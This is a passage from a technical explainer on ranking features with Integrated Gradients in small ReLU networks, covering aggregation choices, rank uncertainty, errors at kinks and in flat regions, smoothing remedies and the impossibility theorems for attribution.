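A few rows with large scores can dominate a feature's mean score. This happens easily in a ReLU network, where a unit may switch on only above some threshold. Suppose feature A scores 0.3 in each of 100 rows, while feature B scores 5 in ten rows and 0 in the rest. B has the higher mean absolute score (0.5 against 0.3), but A has the higher median (0.3 against 0). The median describes a typical row, so the mean is the better summary if rare, large effects matter, as they would in a model of drug reactions.

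The median is also zero for any feature that equals its baseline value in more than half of the rows. Xie and Al-Moubayed worked with features that were about 87 per cent zeros. They used the mean of 100 training rows as their baseline, and noted that with a zero baseline, one of the scores they were comparing would have been zero wherever the feature was zero.

Averaging the shares rᵢ gives every row the same weight, however far its prediction is from the baseline's. Suppose two features have absolute scores of 9 and 1 in one row, and 0.1 and 0.4 in each of two others. The first feature ranks higher by mean absolute score (3.07 against 0.6), but the second ranks higher by mean share (0.57 against 0.43). Predictions that barely differ from the baseline's shouldn't usually decide the ranking, which is a reason to prefer the mean absolute score by default.

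Giving each person equal weight makes more sense when each contributes many rows. *Development of a Measurement Procedure for Emotional States Detection*, which uses brain signals recorded at the ear, averages the absolute scores within each person and rescales them from 0 to 1. For each person, it keeps features above 0.5 in both classes, or at least the eight closest to that. It then keeps the features that pass in at least five of the sixteen people, so one person with large scores can't decide the group's result.

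Rare features need separate treatment because a diagnosis that one patient in a thousand has will get a low mean score even if it dominates the prediction for that patient. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* counts how often a diagnosis or medication is among the top 10 per cent of features in a patient's record and divides by how often it occurs. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* adds up a medical concept's signed scores over all patients and time steps and then adjusts for frequency, so the scores can cancel out if the concept raises the risk of some patients and lowers that of others. For a small tabular network, the simplest approach is to take the mean absolute score over only the rows where the feature differs from its baseline. This shows how much the feature matters when present and should be reported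 alongside the ordinary mean.

### Units and spread

Changing a feature's units doesn't change its score if the weights change to match, as affine scale invariance requires. If you multiply a feature's values by s, you must divide the weights on it by s to keep the network's output the same. This multiplies the change from the baseline by s and divides the average slope by s, so their product, the score, stays the same. In the loan network, recording income in dollars instead of thousands turns the change of 20 into 20,000 and the average slope of 0.67 into 0.00067, so the score is still 13.33.

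A ranking by raw gradients can change when a feature's units change. At age 30 and income 50, with income in thousands of dollars, the slopes of the approval score are −1.7 for age and +1.0 for income, so age ranks first. If income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 10 and it ranks first instead. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem only if the network still computes the same function. A network retrained on the rescaled data may learn a different function and so get different scores.

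How much a feature varies in the data does affect its rank. In a linear model, the mean absolute score of feature i is

|wᵢ| × mean of |xᵢ − x'ᵢ|

Suppose F = 5x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), where x₁ is always 0.1 or −0.1 and x₂ is always 1 or −1. The mean absolute scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first although its slope is only a fifth as large. This order is right for explaining why predictions in this dataset differ from the baseline's, but ranking the features by the output's sensitivity per unit would put x₁ first.

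A global ranking therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network. If x₂ varied by only 0.1 in another population, its mean absolute score would be 0.1 and x₁ would rank first, even though the network is the same.

A baseline far from the data has the same effect as a large spread. With a baseline of zero, year of birth differs from the baseline by nearly 2,000 in every row, so even a tiny weight on it produces a large score. A baseline within the range of the data avoids this.

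### Features that occupy several columns

Categorical features are usually one-hot encoded, which gives each possible value its own column and sets exactly one of them to 1. In the mushroom data from *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, 22 categorical features become 120 columns. Ranking the columns separately splits each feature's score among its columns. Suppose a feature has ten equally common values, each with a weight of 2 or −2, and the baseline is all zeros. Each column scores ±2 in a tenth of the rows and 0 in the rest, so its mean absolute score is 0.2. A numerical feature with a mean absolute score of 0.5 would outrank all ten columns, even though the categorical feature as a whole changes every prediction by 2.

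*Concise Explanations* averages each column's absolute scores over the dataset, then adds the averages. This gives the correct total of 2 here because, with an all-zero baseline, only one column per row has a non-zero score. The total is wrong when the baseline has its own category. Suppose the baseline applicant rents, the applicant being scored owns a home, and the network is linear with a weight of 5 for renting and 5.2 for owning. The renting column goes from 1 to 0 and scores −5, and the owning column goes from 0 to 1 and scores +5.2.

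- Adding first gives 0.2, which is the difference that owning instead of renting makes to the output.
- Taking absolute values first gives 10.2, which could put housing at the top of the ranking.

The figure of 10.2 also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. We can subtract 5 from both weights and add 5 to the network's constant without changing the output for any real applicant, since everyone has exactly one category. The weights are then 0 and 0.2, and taking absolute values first gives 0.2. Adding first gives 0.2 with either set of weights. An all-zero baseline doesn't solve the problem, because it represents someone who neither rents nor owns. With that baseline, the same change lowers the score for owning from 5.2 to 0.2.

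For signals, too, the ranking depends on whether scores are added before or after taking absolute values, and practice varies. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* adds up each variable's signed scores over twelve hourly readings, takes the absolute value for each patient and averages over patients. This measures the variable's net effect. Averaging absolute scores over time instead counts effects that later cancel, so a signal that raises the output and then lowers it by the same amount still gets a high score. Either order is defensible for a signal if the report states which one it uses, but for a one-hot feature only adding first makes sense.

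### Near-ties and rank uncertainty

When the scores for one prediction of one network are exact, even a small gap between two features is real. A global ranking is less certain because it depends on which rows are in the dataset. A ranking meant to describe the task, rather than one particular network, also depends on the training sample and on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Networks that predict equally well can produce conflicting explanations of the same data. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) treat the training sample and the seed as separate sources of error.

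The bootstrap measures how much the scores and ranking vary with the choice of rows. Each of about 1,000 repeats draws as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement, and recomputes the mean absolute scores and the ranking. The network doesn't need to run again, since each row already has its scores. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) reports its top ten features this way, for a model of instabilities in fusion plasmas. The plasma's elongation comes first, with a mean absolute score of 0.342 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.328 to 0.356. Vertical position is second at 0.218, well below that interval. The intervals apply to one trained network, so they don't show whether another training run would give the same order.

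The share of bootstrap samples in which one feature outranks another is a better guide to near-ties than whether their separate intervals overlap. Suppose two features have absolute scores of 1.1 and 1.0 in one row, 3.1 and 3.0 in another, 0.2 and 0.1 in a third, and 5.1 and 5.0 in a fourth. Their means are 2.375 and 2.275, and both vary widely between bootstrap samples, so the intervals overlap. But the first feature leads in every row, so it also has the higher mean in every sample.

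If the rows come from a time series, neighbouring rows resemble each other, so resampling them one at a time makes the intervals too narrow. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) resamples blocks of data instead. The thesis estimates Singapore's current GDP growth from about seventy variables, using a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and a recurrent network among other models. It ranks the top ten predictors separately for the periods before, during and after the Covid pandemic.

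Variation between training runs requires more networks. Train several with different seeds and different samples of the training data, then rank the features for each network on the same rows, with the same baseline and the same rule for combining scores. Five networks might give these mean absolute scores:

| Feature | Scores in the five networks | Mean | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.9, 2.3, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.1 | 1 |
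| B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7 | 2–3 |
| C | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 2–3 |
| D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1 | 4 |

B outranks C in three networks and C outranks B in two, so the combined ranking should put A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Paillard and colleagues summarise the agreement between rankings by averaging the Spearman correlation, a correlation between ranks, over all pairs of rankings. Here the average is 0.88, which is useful for comparing methods, but you can't tell from it that all the disagreement is between B and C.

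Paillard and colleagues use linearity to show that averaging the signed scores of several networks row by row gives exactly the scores of the averaged network. The averaged network must average the same output that the scores explain, so scores for logits don't match a network that averages probabilities. The equality also fails for absolute scores. If a feature scores +1 in one network and −1 in another, the averaged network gives it 0, while the mean of the absolute scores is 1. Averaging before taking absolute values therefore ranks the features of the averaged network, while taking absolute values within each network first describes how strongly a typical network responds to each feature.

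Training can also affect how concentrated the scores are. *Concise Explanations* measures this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal absolute scores and approaches 1 when one feature has nearly all of the total. For logistic regression on spam emails, adversarial training, which perturbs each training row in the direction that most increases the loss, raised the index by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 per cent. A penalty on the size of the weights raised the index by 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 per cent. More concentrated scores make a shorter list of features, but they come from a differently trained model, so they can't separate near-ties in a network already in use.

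### Two published rankings

*Multilayer Perceptron Network Discriminates Larval Zebrafish Genotype using Behaviour* (Fusco and Allen, 2022) ranked features of a small ReLU network. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) did the same for a much larger one that detects depression from electrical brain signals.

| Study | Network | Baseline | Combining the scores | Ranked highest | Check |
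|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusco and Allen | 41 inputs, three hidden layers of 80 ReLU units | Not stated | Signed mean over the dataset and ten networks | Movement features recorded in the dark | Other layer sizes gave similar scores |
| Šarčević and Frid | Deep convolutional network, 19 electrodes × 400 readings | Zero signal, random noise | Absolute mean over time, then people, then five networks | Four electrodes on the right of the head: T6, O2, F4, T4 | Other baselines and attribution methods |

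The zebrafish networks distinguish fish with a mutation linked to Parkinson's disease from healthy fish, with an average validation accuracy of 84 per cent. Fusco and Allen filmed the fish in the light and then in sudden darkness. They suggest that the features from the dark period score higher because the fish move more then. Several measures of speed and distance scored near zero, which they took as a sign that the network had not clearly learned how to use them.

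Cancellation is another possible explanation. Fusco and Allen standardised every feature to a mean of zero and averaged signed scores over the whole dataset. With a baseline of zero, a linear model would then give every feature a mean score of exactly zero, however heavily it relied on the feature. Their network isn't linear and their baseline is unknown, so the size of the effect is unclear. The average distance travelled differed visibly between the two groups of fish, and mean absolute scores would show whether the network used it. Fusco and Allen also suggest dropping low-scoring features, but this could remove features the network relies on if cancellation produced the low scores.

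The error bars in the zebrafish study show the standard deviation over ten networks trained on the same 85 per cent of the data, so they capture the effect of the seed but not of the training sample. Fusco and Allen recognise this and recommend repeating the analysis on other splits.

Šarčević and Frid varied the training sample by training five networks on different subsets of existing recordings of 140 people, half of them with depression. They tested each network only on people who were not in its training data. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of features the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. Tau stayed high when they changed the baseline. The ranking from Integrated Gradients also agreed closely with those from Grad-CAM (0.93) and from shuffling one electrode's signal at a time (0.89). The ranking from DeepSHAP,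 a relative of DeepLIFT, agreed much less with those from Integrated Gradients and all the other methods (0.36 to 0.44).

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. Grad-CAM doesn't score individual electrodes precisely, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient times input, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. High agreement between the supplemented Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is therefore partly to be expected. DeepSHAP used 40 randomly chosen training segments as its baselines, so some of its disagreement with Integrated Gradients may come from the choice of baseline rather than the method.

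The order of the electrodes is also less certain than a bar chart makes it look. The Gini index for Integrated Gradients was only 0.226, which means that the scores were fairly evenly spread over the 19 electrodes. Šarčević and Frid mistakenly read a low index as a sign of concentration. The scores also varied between the five networks by more than half of their mean. If the scores of all electrodes rose and fell together, the order could still be stable, but otherwise neighbouring ranks are probably ties. Counting how many of the five networks put T6 above O2 would help to show whether the order is stable.

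## Errors at ReLU kinks and in flat regions

Exact integration removes sampling error, but the ranking can still be misleading because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. The scores can change abruptly between nearby inputs, and they can be zero for features that the network uses.

### Jumps between nearby inputs

A small change in the input can reverse the ranking. An example is the function max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 0.99), x₁ is larger than x₂ everywhere on the path except at the baseline, so the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, and so are the scores. At (0.99, 1), x₂ is larger instead, and the scores are 0 and 1. The two inputs are only 0.014 apart, and the output is 1 at both.

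Both pairs of scores correctly identify the feature that the output followed, but the size of the gap between the two scores in each pair is misleading. At (1, 0.99), x₁ has all of the attribution, yet resetting it to 0 would lower the output only from 1 to 0.99.

The jump occurs because the unit's weighted sum, x₁ − x₂, is exactly zero at the baseline. The unit is then on for the whole path if x₁ ends up larger and for none of it if x₂ does. If the weighted sum at the baseline, z', is not zero, the active share changes gradually. A change of d in the weighted sum at the input changes the active share by at most d/|z'|. With the baseline (0, 0.1), for example, z' is −0.1:

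| Input | Active share | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

In a network with one hidden layer, the scores can jump only if some unit's kink passes through the baseline. With a zero baseline, each unit's value before the ReLU is its bias, so the units to check are those with zero or very small biases.

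You can find them by dividing |z'| and |z| by the length of the unit's weight vector, which gives the distances from the baseline and from the input to the unit's kink. For the first input above, these distances are 0 and 0.007. If both are small, scoring a few inputs on the other side of the kink shows whether the ranking changes. The completeness check can't detect the problem. When the input crosses a kink that passes through the baseline, the score of feature i jumps by vⱼwⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), up to sign, and these jumps cancel across the features.

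### A path that lies on a kink

For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), where the whole path lies on the kink and the scores do not exist, software returns scores anyway, because it assigns ReLU a slope at zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, note that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use a slope of 0. Any value from 0 to 1 would be legitimate, since a line with such a slope touches the ReLU at zero and never rises above it. The choice determines the scores:

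| Network | Scores with slope 0 | With slope 1/2 | With slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

Both networks compute max(x₁, x₂), so with the usual slope of 0 at the kink, the ranking depends on how the function is written. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives two more examples, ReLU(−z) + z and the average of that expression with ReLU(z). Both equal ReLU(z) everywhere, but the usual convention gives them slopes of 1 and 0.5 at z = 0.

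Setting ReLU's slope at zero to 1/2 would fix the max example, but not every case. ReLU(ReLU(z)) is the same function as ReLU(z), but the chain rule would then give it a slope of 1/4 at zero. The slopes of these two expressions agree only if the chosen value is 0 or 1, while those of ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) + z agree only if it is 1/2, so no single convention works for every network.

In practice, this breaks three of the axioms that Integrated Gradients is supposed to satisfy:

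- Implementation invariance fails because the two networks in the table get different scores.
- Symmetry fails because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable and have equal values, but their scores differ.
- Dummy fails if we subtract the second network from the first. The result outputs zero for every input, yet its scores are −1 and 1.

Completeness still holds in all these examples, so the sum of the scores gives no warning.

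The uniqueness theorems avoid the problem by excluding such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues first show, layer by layer, that the kinks of a ReLU network have zero volume. The maximum of two analytic functions can have a kink only where the two are equal, and two different analytic functions are equal only on a set of zero volume. Their theorem then requires that the part of each path lying on kinks have zero length.

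The 2022 wording leaves unclear how to measure that set. If the measure were area, the path to (1, 1) would meet the condition, because a diagonal line has zero area. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate the condition more precisely, requiring that the fraction of the path's length lying on kinks be zero. For max at (1, 1) that fraction is 1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Exact zeros are more common than the theory predicts because rounding turns very small weighted sums into zeros. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changing the ReLU's slope at zero from 0 to 1 altered at least one training gradient for 40 per cent of the weight sets in 32-bit arithmetic, PyTorch's default, for all of them in 16-bit and for none in 64-bit.

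Accidental zeros of this kind matter less for attribution than for training, because one affected gradient among a hundred hardly changes the average slope. A unit whose weighted sum is zero at both the baseline and the input is a more serious problem. This can easily happen when two columns of a table hold equal values. Higher precision doesn't help there, since x₁ − x₂ is exactly zero at every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1) in any precision. In other cases, whether the unit is on depends on rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a unit that should be exactly at its kink is on. It is safer to flag any unit with both |z| and |z'| below a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, and treat the features it connects as unranked.

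### How quickly the scores can change

For the scores to be Lipschitz, there must be a fixed number K such that

‖IG(x) − IG(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz continuity as a stability axiom, along with the weaker requirement of continuity, which only rules out jumps. Plain gradients satisfy neither in practice. Lundstrom and colleagues proved in 2022 that Integrated Gradients can also fail to be Lipschitz on ReLU networks, but that it is Lipschitz whenever the network's gradient is.

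Their counterexample is |x₁ − x₂| with the baseline (0, 0) and the inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2), a distance ε apart. The slope in x₁ is −1 along the first path and +1 along the second, so the score of x₁ changes from −1 to 1. (The published proof reverses these signs, but the size of the jump is correct.) The score changes by 2 however small ε is, so no fixed K is large enough.

For the positive result, suppose that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, that the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, and that the feature's values span a range of width R. The score of feature i is then Lipschitz with a constant of at most M + RL/2. The proof compares the scores at two inputs, x and y, with the same baseline:

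1. Write each score as the change in the feature times the average slope.
2. The two changes in the feature differ by at most ‖x − y‖. Multiplied by a slope of at most M, this contributes at most M‖x − y‖.
3. At position α, the two paths are α‖x − y‖ apart, so their slopes differ by at most Lα‖x − y‖. The average of α over the path is 1/2, so the average slopes differ by at most L‖x − y‖/2.
4. Multiply this by the change in the feature, which is at most R, and add the two contributions.

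A ReLU network has no finite L, because its slopes jump at the kinks.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) contains a local version, which assumes a continuous gradient near the input. For a ReLU network, a smooth neighbourhood of the input is not enough. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(1 − 2 min(x₁, x₂))

with the baseline (0, 0). Around (1, 1), the output is zero and all slopes are zero, so the nearest kink is far from the input. But in the first half of the path, the output follows whichever feature is smaller. The scores are 0 and −1 at (1, 0.99), and −1 and 0 at (0.99, 1). In a deeper network, the distance to the nearest kink therefore has to be checked along the whole path, not just at its ends.

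### Flat regions

Flat regions cause a different problem, because features score zero when the whole path lies in one. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) is off at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (0.9, 0.9), so it is off along the whole straight path between them, and both features score zero. Yet at (1.1, 1.1) the output is 0.2, and both features contribute to it.

The loan network has the same problem. An applicant aged 20 with an income of 30 has an approval score of 0. At age 30 with an income of 47, the score is still 0, so Integrated Gradients attributes zero to both age and income. An income just above 48 would raise the score. The zeros are correct because there is no difference in score to explain, but they don't mean that the network ignores age and income.

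If every unit connected to a feature has an active share of zero, the feature's zero score comes from a flat region. If those units have positive active shares, their contributions must have cancelled. The flat region extends to the nearest kink. At (0.9, 0.9), the weighted sum is −0.2, so the kink is 0.2/√2 = 0.14 away. Scores at inputs within that distance will all be zero, so a test with very small perturbations would miss the problem.

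*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) addresses vanishing gradients in language models by combining a measure of curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change, with two other measures, one based on the model's attention and one on masking words. Curvature would not help in a ReLU network, because it is zero wherever it is defined. It would hardly help in the paper's own example either, the flat part of a softplus, where the slope and the curvature are both about 0.00005 at a weighted sum of −10.

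If the output goes flat at the final ReLU, a better remedy is to apply Integrated Gradients to the weighted sum before that ReLU. For the loan applicant, this sum is −1 at both points. The scores are −17 for age and +17 for income, which shows that both features matter and that their effects cancelled out. If the flat units are deeper inside the network, a baseline on the other side of the kink, such as an approved applicant, also gives non-zero scores.

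### Rises and falls that cancel

A feature can also score zero although the output changes a great deal along the path. The function

T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then returns to 0 at x = 2. A drug that works at a medium dose but not at a high one would have this shape. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is +1 for half of the path and −1 for the other half, so the score is 0. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the same result, because x is the only feature and the output has not changed.

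For T(x₁) + 0.5x₂ at the input (2, 1), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.5, so x₂ ranks first. The score of x₁ is 0 because two contributions cancel. The first unit of T is active along the whole path and adds 2, while the second is active along half of it and subtracts 2. The share of the path on which each unit is active is a better sign of this cancellation than scores at nearby inputs, since x₁ still scores only 0.1 at x₁ = 1.9.

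Another way to detect cancellation is to average the absolute value of the slope:

|xᵢ − x'ᵢ| × ∫₀¹ |∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ| dα

This quantity is 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Computing it takes no extra gradients if the slope on each linear segment is already known. It is zero in a flat region, so it distinguishes the two kinds of zero score. It cannot replace the score because it has no sign and does not satisfy completeness.

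Using more baselines can also reveal the effect. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average output of T is 0.5, and expected gradients gives x a score of −0.5 at x = 2. The negative score means that x = 2 lowers the output relative to its average over the baselines.

### Smoothing the network or the scores

The 2022 theorem suggests an obvious remedy for jumps, which is to smooth the network. One way is to replace each ReLU with a softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, where a larger β makes the corner sharper. A second way is to add random noise to the input many times and average the scores, as SmoothGrad does with plain gradients. A third is Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), a 2026 method that replaces the scores with a more stable formula. Here are the results for the examples above, with β = 10, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature,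 and ERIG's default setting:

| Example | Exact scores | Softplus | Noisy inputs | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max at (1, 0.99) | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.56, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| max at (0.99, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.48, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0.9, 0.9) | 0, 0 | 0.006, 0.006 | 0.003, 0.003 | 0, 0 |
| T at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Softplus and noise both turn the reversal into a near-tie, which better describes two features that differ by 0.01. The order still changes between the two inputs, as it should when the larger feature changes. In the flat region, both remedies give non-zero scores, but these are so small that almost any other feature would outrank them. Neither remedy reduces cancellation much.

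With softplus, the scores depend on β. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's result on softplus approximations means that they approach the ReLU network's scores, wherever those exist, as β grows. At (1, 0.99), the score of x₁ is 0.51 with β = 10 but 0.93 with β = 1,000. A larger β sharpens the corner but also raises the Lipschitz bound without limit. For max with features between 0 and 1, the bound is 1 + β/4, or 3.5 for β = 10. Softplus can also break implementation invariance. ReLU(z) and ReLU(ReLU(z)) are identical, but their softplus versions are not, so two implementations of the same network can become different networks.

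Averaging scores over noisy inputs avoids this, because it needs only the original network's scores at those inputs. But the averaged scores add up to the average output over the noisy inputs minus F(x'). For max at (1, 0.99), this sum is 1.05 instead of 1. If we add the same noise to the baseline as to the input, the whole path shifts, and the averages are exactly the Integrated Gradients scores of a smoothed network whose output is the average of F over the noise. The Lipschitz result then applies to them.

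*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares ordinary Integrated Gradients with the average of its scores over ten noisy copies of each image, on six large image models. With 200 gradient evaluations in both cases, averaging reduced the largest change in the scores under small random perturbations by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5. On a small network with exact scores, averaging over a thousand noisy copies takes little time. The difficulty is choosing the noise, which should be proportional to each feature's spread and makes no sense for one-hot columns.

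ERIG divides each change in output along the path among the features, using positive weights that sum to 1. A feature's weight is proportional to exp(slope²/τ), so a larger τ makes the weights more equal. The default is τ = 3. On the same image models, ERIG reduced the largest change in the scores by a factor of more than 1,500 compared with Integrated Gradients. Much of this reduction is expected, because nearly equal weights over many thousands of pixels let each score change only slightly in absolute terms. On a measure that accounts for the size of the scores, the improvement was a factor of 4 to 84. The theory behind ERIG assumes a Lipschitz gradient, and for ReLU networks its bound grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks. In the max example, the jump is smaller but still present.

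ERIG is also unsuitable for ranking the features of a small network. For the loan applicant whose approval score rises from 0 to 2, ERIG gives age 1.30 and income 0.70, although the higher age lowered the score. If we added a third feature that the network ignores, ERIG would give it 0.40. An appendix to the paper discusses a signed version, which would address the wrong sign for age but not necessarily the nonzero value for the ignored feature.

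Another option is to train the network so that its scores are more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) does this by combining adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Its stability analysis covers a single layer with a differentiable activation, so it doesn't extend to ReLU units whose kinks pass through the baseline. For a network already in use, the safest approach is to keep the exact scores, also compute the noisy average, and report a tie wherever the average gives two features nearly equal scores.

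## What the scores do not show about the network

The scores account for the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. People who rank features often want to know something else, such as what would happen if a feature changed or which measurements carry information about the target, and even exact, stable scores can mislead them about that.

### Behaviour near the input

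With the baseline 0 and the input 1, the output of each of these networks rises by 1, so x scores 1 in all three:

| Network | Score of x | Slope near the input | Change in output if x rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| 1.5 ReLU(x) − 1.5 ReLU(x − 2/3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 ReLU(x) − 6 ReLU(x − 2/3) | 1 | −3 | −0.3 |

The output of the third network rises to 2 at x = 2/3 and falls to 1 at x = 1. Raising x further would lower the output, although x has a positive score.

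We can build such a network for any score s and any slope m near the input. The network a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(x − 2/3) has both if

a = (3s − m)/2 and b = 3(m − s)/2

For several features, we can add up one such network per feature. By the linearity and dummy axioms, each feature keeps the score and the slope from its own network, so we can't infer anything about the slopes near the input from the scores alone. Knowing a limit on the size of the slopes helps only when the scores are large. For example, if no slope exceeds 3 in size, the score of x must be more than 2 before we can conclude that the output rises over the last third of the path.

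### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved general results of this kind. They rest on three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, which means that it contains functions that can bend between the baseline and the region around the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
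- The question concerns changes of a definite size around the input, and the baseline lies outside that range.

Under these assumptions, the scores can fail to improve on random guessing. A test might use only the scores to answer a yes-or-no question such as "does the output rise if x increases by 0.1?" Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes on any network where yes is correct, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering no on any network where no is correct. Guessing yes with probability q, without using the scores, gives sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, which sum to 1. For any test based on the scores, the sum is also at most 1.

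Two of the networks above are enough to show why:

1. For the network x, the correct answer is yes. For 3 ReLU(x) − 6 ReLU(x − 2/3), it is no.
2. Both give x a score of 1, so the test answers yes with the same probability q for both.
3. It is therefore right with probability q on the first network and 1 − q on the second. Its worst cases can't be better than these, so sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1.

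Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorems to three tasks. The first is describing local behaviour, as in this example. The second is finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on. In the table, the output of the network with slope 0 does not change with small changes in x, even though x has a score of 1. For the network −ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x − 2/3), x has a score of 0, but the slope is 2. The third task is algorithmic recourse, which means advising someone on how to get a different decision. If the output of the third network in the table were a loan applicant's rating, an applicant who raised x because of its positive score would get a lower rating.

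The theorems cover worst cases, and the networks people train may be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on small ReLU networks and plotted the rate of correct yes answers against the rate of false ones. They conclude that users should first define the question precisely, and that evaluating the model repeatedly can then answer it better than many more complex attribution methods.

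Evaluating a small network many times takes little computation. We can use 20,000 random nearby inputs to estimate the share at which increasing x raises the output, with a standard error of at most 0.35 percentage points. We don't need sampling to study one feature at a time. Changing one feature while the others stay fixed moves the input along a straight line, so ExactLine can find every breakpoint on that line and give the exact response.

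Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear. The theorems limit what we can infer from its scores, but later papers sometimes overstate them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Uses that the theorems leave intact

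The theorems concern particular uses of the scores, such as inferring how the output changes around the input. Someone can still use the scores to divide F(x) − F(x') among the input features, for example to split up the gap between a customer's insurance premium and the baseline premium.

A non-zero score shows that the output depends on the feature somewhere on the path. The network may still use a feature whose score is zero, because the path can lie in a flat region or positive and negative gradients along it can cancel.

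Bilodeau and colleagues name two exceptions. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the feature's change from baseline gives its slope everywhere. For infinitesimally small changes, the gradient gives the change in output by definition. The first exception extends to any ReLU network in which no hidden unit switches on or off along the path, because the network is then linear between baseline and input. These slopes remain correct around the input up to the nearest kink. On a small network, it is easy to check from the active shares whether any unit switches.

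A more radical response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It builds the full model's attributions by combining those of indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside. The theorems don't cover a method without completeness, but such a method could still give wrong answers about local changes. The user would also lose the check that the scores add up to the change in output.

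### Interactions between features

At the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), each of these networks gives both features a score of 0.5:

| Network | Output at (1, 1) | Output with one feature reset to 0 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first network, each feature contributes half of the output on its own. In the second, both features are needed, and in the third, either one is enough. The scores are identical in all three cases, even though someone deciding which feature to monitor, or which one an applicant should change, would treat these cases very differently.

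The last column measures the interaction between features i and j:

F(x) − F(x with i reset) − F(x with j reset) + F(x with both reset)

The result is zero if the effects of the two resets add up. For ten features, computing it for every pair takes 56 evaluations of the network: one for the input, ten with one feature reset and 45 with two reset. Second derivatives, the usual measure of interaction in smooth functions, can't be used here because they are zero away from the kinks.

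An interaction can also leave both features with a score of zero even though the output depends on both. The function |x₁ − x₂|, which equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), is zero at the input (1, 1) and at the baseline (0, 0), and both features score zero. Yet changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the interaction is −2.

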